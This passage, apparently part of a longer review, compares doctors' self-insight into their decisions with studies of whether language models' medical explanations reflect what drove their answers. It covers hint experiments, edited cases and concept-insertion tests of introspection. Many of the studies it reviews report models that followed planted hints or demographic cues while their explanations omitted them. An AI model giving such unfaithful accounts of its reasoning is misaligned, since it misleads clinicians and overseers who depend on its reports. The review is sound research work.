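Judging 130 invented patients on a computer differs from practising medicine, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Kirwan and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I*, found a correlation of 0.90 between rheumatologists' assessments of written "paper patients" and their assessments of the equivalent real patients in person. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis from the Plymouth group, cites a less reassuring study by Chaput de Saintonge and Hathaway, which compared diagnoses of ear problems made in real life, from a written description, and from a description with a photograph. Agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45.

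The random cue values may be a bigger problem. In real patients, risk factors tend to occur together, and Harries suggests that experts may recognise familiar clusters from a few key features. Randomly generated cases break up those clusters, so the Plymouth task may have kept the doctors from using some of their skill.

The rheumatologists also provide evidence on whether a doctor has a settled policy to know about. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, Kirwan and Currey had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart. Their judgements correlated at 0.70 across the year, and at 0.76 between duplicate cases judged on the same occasion. Most of the inconsistency was therefore ordinary variation from one judgement to the next, and the underlying policies had barely changed. The judgements predicted by a formula fitted to each doctor were steadier,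 correlating at 0.83.

What a doctor would do in a similar case is therefore fairly stable, but the doctor may not know what that is. Evans and colleagues cite research by Kirwan's group as showing that rheumatologists also had limited insight.

### Looking at information and using it

Harries looks for an explanation of the mismatch in a thesis that covers several kinds of judgement, including prescribing for migraine and the menopause as well as for cholesterol. In all of them, about four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced the average doctor. The weights doctors said they gave the cues matched their actual weights moderately well, but the doctors overrated certain cues.

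Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, tested whether doctors know their own policies but find it hard to express them as numbers. They asked 32 general practitioners to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. The doctors recognised the policy they had stated no better than the one the researchers had derived from their decisions. Harries rejected the idea that the doctors had insight they could not state. The thesis also rejects the possibility that the mismatch was an artefact of using a simple additive formula.

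In a second experiment, the computer hid the cues, and 30 general practitioners chose which ones to uncover before making each decision. The cues they uncovered resembled the ones they had rated as important, but the cues that influenced their decisions did not. Harries and colleagues suggest that these doctors know how much attention they give to each piece of information.

This makes it seem less likely that the doctors were making up their reasons. A doctor who reads the family history carefully and then prescribes exactly as before can honestly say "I took the family history into account." The doctor correctly remembers reading it, and the mistake is to infer that reading it changed the prescription.

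Doctors' stated policies also seem to reflect shared ideas of good practice. Harries found that the stated policies agreed with one another more than the doctors' actual policies did, as one would expect if the stated ones came partly from a shared idea of how to prescribe. The two explanations are compatible, since a doctor's idea of good prescribing also guides which cues the doctor looks at.

### Where wrong reasons come from

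The idea that people work out their reasons from general knowledge goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In its best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered.

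Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked for the reason behind a decision, they report what they judge to be a plausible cause of such a decision, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. The report is correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Women read a long application for a counselling job, in which the experimenters varied details such as the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers then rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence and −0.31 for how much they liked her. People who had never seen the application, and heard only a one-line description of each detail, predicted the effects as accurately as the readers did on both ratings.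 Critics later reanalysed the data with different statistics and concluded that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

The stocking experiment limits how far one can trust the Plymouth doctors' denials. The doctors were ruling out items on a list of respectable medical considerations, whereas the shoppers wrongly ruled out something that nobody thinks of as a reason. A doctor's assurance that age played no part in a decision may be fairly good evidence, but the same doctor's assurance that the previous patient's outcome made no difference is much weaker evidence.

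Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would sound silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds a philosophical objection, arguing that the stocking case tests whether people know the causes of their decision, which is different from introspecting on the decision process itself. That distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't help the examiner much, because someone who asks why a doctor skipped the D-dimer is usually asking about causes.

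### When people report their thinking accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a theory of when verbal reports are accurate. In their account, people can report information they paid attention to, as long as it is still in short-term memory. If it is no longer there, or if they never paid attention to it, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

Some of the evidence for accurate reports is very strong. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were following before placing each card, and the placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly used questions that could not have drawn on memory. By their account, many questions came too late, some called for a summary of many decisions instead of an account of one, and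 others included so much background that people could answer without remembering anything.

By these standards, the Plymouth study was a hard test for the doctors because they had to summarise 130 decisions at once. Chart-stimulated recall is better in that respect, because the examiner asks about one patient and the doctor has the chart as a reminder. It does badly in other respects. The examiner usually asks long after the decision has left short-term memory, and Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time. A question such as "I see you skipped the D-dimer; why was that?" also gives a well-read doctor nearly everything needed to construct an answer.

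The expert who recognised the clot at a glance may have no steps to report. Ericsson and Simon say that the intermediate stages of immediate recognition don't generally enter short-term memory, and that practice makes other steps automatic. If so, the doctors whose judgement an examiner would most like to understand are often the least able to describe it, and a novice who worked through the score step by step could give a more accurate account.

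Ericsson and Simon point out that people can't use memory to answer questions about how they would have reacted in different circumstances, because there was never anything to remember. A doctor who says "I would have ordered a D-dimer first" is making a prediction. It may be a good one, but the examiner can't treat it as a report of what happened that day.

### People choosing homes and films

Recent work finds better self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each with nine attributes such as size or plot quality. They then said how much each attribute had mattered. Morris and colleagues fitted models to each person's choices and compared the fitted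 weights with the stated ones.

The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and it was 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists who saw a description of the home-rental task had predicted 0.44 on average, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

Morris and colleagues also checked whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices. They showed each person's choices to an observer, and paid observers according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. People's reports of their own weights still explained more of the variation in the fitted weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. This suggests privileged access, meaning that people had information about their own processing that an observer of their behaviour lacked. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage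 could also come from other private knowledge, such as memories of past house-hunting.

Bad luck or poor methods may not explain the general practitioners' results. Morris and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that everybody weighs up all the attributes, when only 40% of their own participants did and many used short cuts. But Harries had looked for an artefact of this general kind in the doctors' data and not found one.

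The tasks differ in ways that probably matter more. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed high when those people were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). The experimenters had also told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The two projects measured accuracy differently, so the 0.80 for the homes can't be compared directly with the 7 doctors out of 33 for family history.

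Professional training may also explain why the results differ. A general practitioner knows that family history belongs in a good answer, and so can cite it whether or not it had any effect. People choosing a rented flat have no such standard to meet, and can say without embarrassment that they don't care about the kitchen. If this guess is right, training makes stated reasons better as justifications but less reliable as reports of what influenced the decision.

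Accuracy also varied between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured traits including how introspective people said they were, but none predicted accuracy. An examiner therefore has little basis for judging whether a particular doctor is one of the accurate ones.

### What is left of the argument

A clinician's account of a decision partly shows how the clinician reached it. Clinicians seem to know roughly what they looked at, but they are much less reliable about how much it influenced them, and chart-stimulated recall asks them at a bad time to find out. Even so, in the 1993 Ontario study, these interviews separated doctors in professional trouble from ordinary ones about as well as any test did. We would expect them to work rather poorly if they counted as evidence only when the accounts were accurate.

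The trainee's false account still shows that the trainee can now apply the Wells score to a patient, so the claim that an inaccurate account is no evidence about reasoning also goes too far. But the account is no evidence about how the trainee reasoned that day.

So the argument fails as it stands, because the value of interviewing a clinician doesn't depend entirely on the account being true. The best explanation is that the same knowledge may produce both the clinician's decision and the justification. An expert who learned the Wells score years ago, applied it to many patients and was corrected by senior colleagues may now recognise a likely clot without counting anything. If the expert explains the decision by citing the score, the explanation is wrong about the moment of decision but roughly right about where the skill came from. An examiner who hears a sound justification therefore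 has reason to expect sound decisions, even if the doctor didn't think of the justification at the time.

Nisbett and Wilson came close to this idea when they tried to explain some evidence against their view. Earlier studies had found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different pieces of evidence. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that these people had learned explicit rules for weighing the evidence, more or less followed them, and recited them when asked. They took this as a reason to deny that the experts were introspecting. For an examiner it is good news, because someone who knows a rule and follows it will give a useful answer whether or not they arrive at it by introspection.

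But Nisbett and Wilson had not tested this explanation, though they thought it likely. They proposed asking experts how much weight they give each factor before the experts saw any cases. If those answers predicted the experts' decisions as well as answers given afterwards, the later answers would not depend on any memory of deciding. The Plymouth results also show that doctors don't always act on what they know. The doctors knew that diabetes and family history both matter, but only diabetes affected what most of them did.

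There is no comparable reason to assume this link in a language model. Doctors usually learn to decide and to explain together, on the same patients, in front of supervisors who object when the two don't match. Models learn from text full of good justifications, so a model could become very good at writing them without its choice of test depending on them. The same learned knowledge could also drive both, as it seems to in a good clinician. A fluent answer about the Wells score fits either possibility. To find out which is true, someone has to compare how much the model says each finding counted with how much it actually did, or change the facts of the case and see whether the recommendation changes as the stated reason predicts.

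## Whether a medical model's explanation matches what drove its answer

Researchers have made both kinds of comparison on language models answering medical questions. Most of the results suggest that the models' explanations don't match what drove their answers, although some of the headline percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

### What faithfulness means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A doctor can judge whether a model's account of the Wells score is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation.

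Accuracy means that the answer is right. A model can recommend the correct test but misdescribe why, or recommend the wrong one and describe the mistake faithfully. Honesty also differs from faithfulness, because it depends on what the speaker believes. The Plymouth general practitioners who said that family history influenced their prescribing were probably honest, but many of their accounts were unfaithful. Calling a model's unfaithful explanation a lie assumes that the model represents how it reached the answer and reports something else, which none of the tests below can show.

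It is easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses of hospital cases and on how closely their reasoning matched an expert panel's. The two scores correlated at 0.85, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But models that guessed each diagnosis from a familiar pattern and then wrote the textbook justification for it would produce the same correlation.

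An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the program reached them.

A test needs something more exact. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a new factor into a question and records two things:

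- influence: 1 if the factor changes the answer, 0 if it doesn't
- mention: 1 if the explanation cites the factor, 0 if it doesn't

A faithful explanation mentions a factor if and only if that factor changed the answer. Over many questions, faithfulness is measured as the correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. The correlation is 1 if the explanations are perfectly faithful and 0 if they carry no information about what mattered.

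By this definition, an explanation can fail in two ways. It can cite something that made no difference, as the doctors did with family history, or leave out something that did, as the shoppers did with the position of the stockings. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are, and for which tasks, instead of classifying them as faithful or unfaithful.

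### Early demonstrations

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In one task, models had to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous story. The researchers added weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible choice. The models sometimes chose according to a social stereotype and then cited the weak evidence as the reason.

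In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

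In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced a model's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. Presumably it had learned to do addition and to explain it separately.

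The Anthropic researchers could compare the explanation with the calculation itself. In the medical studies, researchers change a model's input and infer what mattered from how the output changes.

### The patient's mental status

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and asked about diagnosis or treatment. The procedure went like this:

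1. A helper model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs.
2. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrote the question so that this information was missing and the rest stayed the same.
3. The model under test answered the original and each rewritten question 50 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
4. GPT-4o read the reasoning and noted which concepts it presented as having influenced the answer.

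The causal effect of a concept is how far the model's answers shift when the concept disappears. Matton and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

effect = sum over the answers of p′ × log(p′ / p)

Here p is the probability of an answer to the original question and p′ is its probability after the removal. If the probabilities don't change, the effect is 0. Suppose a model chooses one treatment 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and removing a fact changes these to 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the effect is about 0.31.

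The implied effect of a concept is the proportion of explanations that present it as an influence. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the causal and implied effects of its concepts. (Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, Matton and colleagues also pool information from similar concepts in other questions.)

One question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low. She is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term management, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, three of the concepts came out as follows:

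| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations implying an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor can legitimately consider whether a patient is alert, so there was no obvious reason to leave it out, as there might be with a preference for female nurses. The explanations probably just reproduced what people usually write about a patient like this. GPT-4o showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

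Claude's faithfulness on this question was −0.27, but the 90% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) runs from −0.75 to 0.22. Across all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30, so the explanations tended to cite what influenced the answers, but not reliably. The intervals for these scores overlap too heavily to conclude that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful. The general practitioners' stated weights also matched their actual weights only moderately, but the measures differ too much to rank doctors against models.

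Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when concepts are correlated. If two facts in a question imply much the same thing, removing one may not change the answer because the model can still use the other.

### Removing the facts a model cites

This problem is much more serious for the next test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps before its answer and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again each time.

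The experiment removed a fact that a reasoning step relied on, although the paper describes this as removing the step itself. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

The other 90% of the steps may still have contributed to the answers, because a case can contain other evidence for the same diagnosis. In an example from Afolabi and colleagues, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and unusual white blood cells with large bubbles full of microbes. The model diagnoses Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and cites all three findings. The first removal blanks out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence mentions his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells would have pointed to the diagnosis. The Wells score has the same redundancy, so removing only the fast pulse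 or only the surgery wouldn't change the plan for the patient with the suspected clot.

Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2020 that tests which erase part of the input assume each part contributes independently of the others. Pieces of medical evidence often don't contribute independently. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound, and suggest removing several facts at once.

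Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing a step made the answer wrong in 5% to 11% of cases where the model had originally been right, and made it right in 14% to 31% of cases where it had been wrong. They say that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and take this as a sign of rationalisation after the fact.

Overall, the removals did slightly more harm than good, which is why accuracy fell for all three models. GPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right and 8 wrong. The removals turned 5% of its right answers wrong and 31% of its wrong answers right, but 5% of 92 is more than 31% of 8. A model that gets a question wrong may also have been unsure of its answer, in which case almost any rewording could change it.

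Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. They removed each clinical concept that a model cited, and the answer changed 23.3% of the time. It changed about 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong, and less often on easy questions than on hard ones.

Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and add a clinical explanation afterwards. Redundant clues would explain the same pattern at least as well. An easy question is often easy because several clues point to the answer, so a model can lose one and still answer correctly.

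Random variation pushes the figure the other way. One of the six models gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question, so some of its answers would have changed no matter what Bolla and colleagues removed. In their worked example, they count "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts whose removal changed the answer, but their summary of the case mentions neither. Because redundancy can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful and noise can do the reverse, neither 10% nor 23.3% is a good estimate of how many stated reasons actually affected the answer.

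### Planted hints and answer positions

Adding something to a question avoids the redundancy problem. If a single extra line changes the answer, that line was a driving factor. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line telling the model which option was correct, and in one condition the hint was wrong:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Acknowledged the hint |
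| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The study's clearest evidence of unfaithful medical explanations comes from giving the models a wrong hint. The hint changed most of the answers, and two of the three models left it out of their reasons. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

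Afolabi and colleagues partly concede that a model trained to follow instructions is bound to go along with a user who announces the answer. This excuses following the hint, but the model's explanation still leaves out the main reason for its answer.

The true rates of acknowledgement may be slightly above the reported zeros. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", and Afolabi and colleagues checked samples by hand, but they could have missed vaguer acknowledgements. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests models designed to reason at length, three other models read any explanation in which such a search finds nothing.

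None of the models acknowledged a correct hint, but a correct hint changed only 9% to 14% of the answers. In most cases the model would have chosen the same option anyway, so leaving the hint out of the explanation was correct.

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used hints that a model might more plausibly meet in practice. Some attributed the option they favoured to a clinical guideline, some to the user, and others to the model's previous answer. The study tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint. No model combined high accuracy with high safety, which the study defined as how well a model resisted hints and acknowledged the ones it followed.

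Their faithfulness score is the proportion of all hinted questions on which the model both switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint. A model that resisted every hint would therefore score zero. A better measure would be how often the model acknowledged the hint when the hint changed its answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested a subtler influence, the position of the correct option. They showed each model three worked examples in which the answer was always B, then a question whose correct answer was not B. Turpin and colleagues had found that this kind of pattern influenced earlier models, but the three models in this test chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, and this time the omission seems faithful, since position had little apparent effect on the answers.

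Oddly, though, Gemini was right on 80% of questions when the correct answer was B, as it was in the examples, and on 97% when it wasn't. That gap looks too big to be chance. Perhaps the examples made Gemini less likely to choose B, in which case its explanations did leave out their influence.

### Changing the patient

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. In their main test, they changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped a word such as "mild" for "severe". They then checked whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether its answer changed.

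In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to be about chronic mountain sickness. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, still reasoned about the acute kind and answered with the same drug.

Xu and colleagues could do the full analysis only for the 11 models with publicly available weights, because they had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial ones. The results for 10,615 edits were:

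| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9%, their paper's headline figure, as the rate at which the reasoning was disconnected from the case. But an unchanged answer may be correct. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edits, and for 98.5% of them they agreed that the original answer was still defensible or that the case was ambiguous. If the patient's age has no bearing on the answer, a model isn't wrong to leave it out. Those explanations are faithful by the if-and-only-if definition, because the edit didn't influence the answer and the explanation contains no claim that it did.

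Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful chain of reasoning should at least reflect that the patient has changed. The mountain sickness example supports them, because the model's text described the question incorrectly. But they acknowledge that their count can't distinguish a model that missed the change from one that processed it and judged it irrelevant without saying so.

The right-hand column is more damaging. The answer changed 28% of the time when the reasoning mentioned the edit (2.9 out of 10.5) and 19% of the time when it didn't (16.6 out of 89.5). The correlation between influence and mention is about 0.07, so a reader can infer almost nothing about whether an edit affected the answer from whether the reasoning mentioned it.

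This is a rough calculation. It combines models that behaved quite differently, and when the automatic rule reported a mention, it was right only about half the time. A second check, which used another model to judge the reasoning by its meaning, raised the 72.9% only to 74.3%. The models always picked the most likely next token, so variation between runs doesn't explain the results, though a trivial change of wording can still change an answer.

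Xu and colleagues also altered the models' reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or changing a number. They then removed the answer and had the model continue from the altered text. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. When they told nine of the models to answer without reasoning, the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points.

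These models could evidently answer most of the questions without relying on what they wrote. They could still see the question, so they could ignore the damaged text and solve the problem again. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", which they note is a weaker criticism than "unfaithful". A decorative account doesn't produce the answer, but it might still correctly describe what did, just as a doctor's note written after a decision can be accurate.

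### Exam questions and superseded models

All of these medical tests used multiple-choice questions, which supply the relevant facts, usually have one right answer, and end when the model picks a letter. The doctor in a chart-stimulated recall interview, by contrast, had to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to stop, often over several visits. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, calls the test by Afolabi and colleagues the closest existing approach to what medicine needs, but says the field still lacks a faithfulness test that uses free text and follows a case over time.

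Exam questions may also make written reasoning seem less important to a model's answer than it is elsewhere. If a model can recognise the answer at once, it doesn't need written steps. On a hard case with many findings to combine, the answer may depend more on those steps. Bolla and colleagues' results would fit this, but they had only 23 hard questions, and redundancy could also explain the pattern.

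The other problem is that most of the models Xu and colleagues tested are small, and developers have since replaced even the three that Afolabi and colleagues used. We can't assume that newer models do better. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, the model built for extended reasoning had the highest proportion of cited concepts that mattered, but this was only about a third. Of the two reasoning models in Xu and colleagues' main analysis, one had a much lower rate of decoupling than the average and the other a slightly higher one.

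*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which includes a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested whether models that handle images as well as text give in when a user pushes a wrong answer. The reasoning and the final answer nearly always agreed, with an average gap of 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges. But the paper counts reasoning as "faithful" whenever the model gives in both in its reasoning and in its answer, or in neither. A model could therefore pass by writing a convincing medical case for the user's wrong answer without mentioning the user.

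### Reasons given after the answer

In all the medical exam tests described above, the models wrote their reasoning before the answer or as part of working towards it, so these tests are closer to thinking aloud than to a chart-stimulated recall interview.

Which tests make sense depends on whether the model gives its reasoning before or after its answer. Xu and colleagues could damage a model's reasoning and see whether the answer got worse, because the reasoning might have helped produce it. A post-hoc explanation comes too late to affect the answer, so it can only be tested for whether it correctly describes the factors that drove the answer.

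Asking afterwards also has the advantage that the request for an explanation cannot change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that asking a model to explain its answer can make the answer less accurate. If the request comes with the question, the researcher may be studying a decision the model would not otherwise have made.

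*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) comes closer to the interview, though the decision it studies isn't a clinical one. Gillani and Baig asked seven models, most of them small, to recommend one of five invented family doctors to a patient and then give a reason in a sentence or two. They varied the details at random, as in the Plymouth study, and collected 40,068 usable responses.

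Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 made a recommendation 31.4 percentage points more likely. Being first on the list also helped. A name that suggested a woman raised the likelihood by 2.5 points compared with one that suggested a man, and Hispanic, South Asian and Black names raised it by between 1.3 and 2.9 points compared with white names. Yet gender or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03% of the stated reasons.

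With effects this small, a doctor's name rarely changed the choice, so leaving it out of the stated reasons was usually not a mistake. But if names changed even one choice in a hundred, they would have appeared in faithful reasons more than 30 times as often as they did in these. Someone who read only the reasons would conclude that names had no effect.

Even here, the reason came in the same reply as the choice, and nobody asked a follow-up question. An examiner could easily adapt the hint experiment to an interview by adding a line to the notes of the patient with the suspected clot, saying that a senior colleague wants a scan. The examiner would let the model choose a test and only then ask why. If the model recommends the D-dimer without that line and the scan with it, but explains the scan entirely by the Wells score, its explanation has left out the colleague's preference, which drove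 the choice.

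## Whether a model can report on its own earlier processing

A doctor who ordered a scan to please a senior colleague may well remember doing so, even if they give the examiner a different reason. But if a language model recommends the scan because of the colleague's note and gives the Wells score as its reason, the information about what drove its answer may be gone by the time the examiner asks, or it may still be there but not be used in the explanation. The hint experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters to an examiner because better questions can only bring out information that is still there.

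### What a model keeps from earlier in a conversation

When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers for that token in a series of stages called layers. These numbers, called internal states or activations, represent the token in its context. For example, the states for "112" in the patient's notes might represent a fast pulse. The model computes the states for each new token partly from those of the tokens before it. Repeating the earlier work for every new token would be slow, so the software keeps a key-value cache of the parts needed for later tokens.

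When an examiner asks in the same conversation why the model skipped the D-dimer, the model can draw on both the transcript and the internal states it computed while reading the notes and choosing the scan. These states are the nearest thing it has to a memory of the decision, and they may contain information it never wrote down, such as how close it came to recommending the D-dimer.

An examiner could also paste the transcript into a new conversation with the same model, or ask a different model to explain the decision:

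| Who explains the decision | What the explanation can draw on | Nearest human equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model, in the same conversation | The text, and the states stored while the model was deciding | The doctor, with the chart and perhaps some memory of the patient |
| A fresh copy of the model, shown the transcript | The text, and the same learned habits | The doctor, rereading the chart of a patient they have completely forgotten |
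| A different model, shown the transcript | The text, and different learned habits | A colleague reading the chart |

The stored states depend only on the model and the text so far, so a fresh copy that receives exactly the same text in the same format will rebuild the original's states, apart from tiny rounding differences. The copy is at a disadvantage only if something has changed, for example if the examiner pastes in the exchange as a quotation or leaves out the reasoning trace. People can't rebuild their earlier states this way, so a doctor who has forgotten a patient can't restore the memory by rereading the chart.

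A model may not use its stored states when it explains itself. It could instead write whatever reason usually goes with such a decision, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Researchers test this by altering the states and checking whether the model's account of itself changes.

### Planting a word in the model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four conditions that a model's report must meet to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This dependence must run through the model's internal states, not through rereading its own answer and drawing conclusions from it, which an outsider could also do. Finally, the model must have registered the state before describing it, which Lindsey's experiments test only indirectly.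 An explanation that cites the Wells score could be accurate and still not count as introspection, if the model would have written it no matter what had led to the scan.

Lindsey's experiment on several of Anthropic's Claude models comes closest to testing recall. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it. When Lindsey next asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

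Lindsey then repeated the exchange while adding a numerical pattern that stands for bread to the model's states. To get this pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's states just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When Lindsey added the pattern to the states for the original sentence, before the planted word, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. Adding it after the planted word, to the states for the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

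The transcript was the same in every condition, so the model's answer can't have depended on the text alone. It drew on internal states from before the word appeared, which is a limited case of a model using its own earlier processing.

It isn't certain that the model consulted an intention. Inserting the concept of bread into a sentence might simply make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word looks like a natural reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which shows that the insertion hadn't overwritten the words, but the model could do this and still have a distorted sense of what the sentence was about.

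Once the model had accepted the planted word as its own, it invented a reason for having thought of it. In the bread example the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it, but in another example it was plausible enough that the model stated it confidently. In fact, Lindsey had put the word there. Likewise, a model asked about the patient with the suspected clot might be able to tell that it had been leaning towards a scan, but not why.

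### Noticing an inserted concept

In a separate experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their states, and asked whether they noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the inserted concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the most favourable settings, and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to notice a thought.

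In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm. The concept was influencing its answer even though it did not report noticing it. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. An examiner's "why?" is closer to this open question than to the one that produced the 20%.

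Lindsey kept inserting the concept while the model was answering, so that experiment tests whether a model can report what is happening in it now, whereas chart-stimulated recall is about the past. To test reports about earlier processing, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, inserted a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They fixed the wording of that exchange, so the insertion left no trace in the text. Afterwards, they asked the model whether a concept had been inserted. It could have found the answer only in the states stored from the first exchange.

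By default, an insertion barely changed the probability of a "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first gave the model a document explaining how stored states carry information forward, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, that probability rose to 39.9% with an insertion but only to 0.8% without one.

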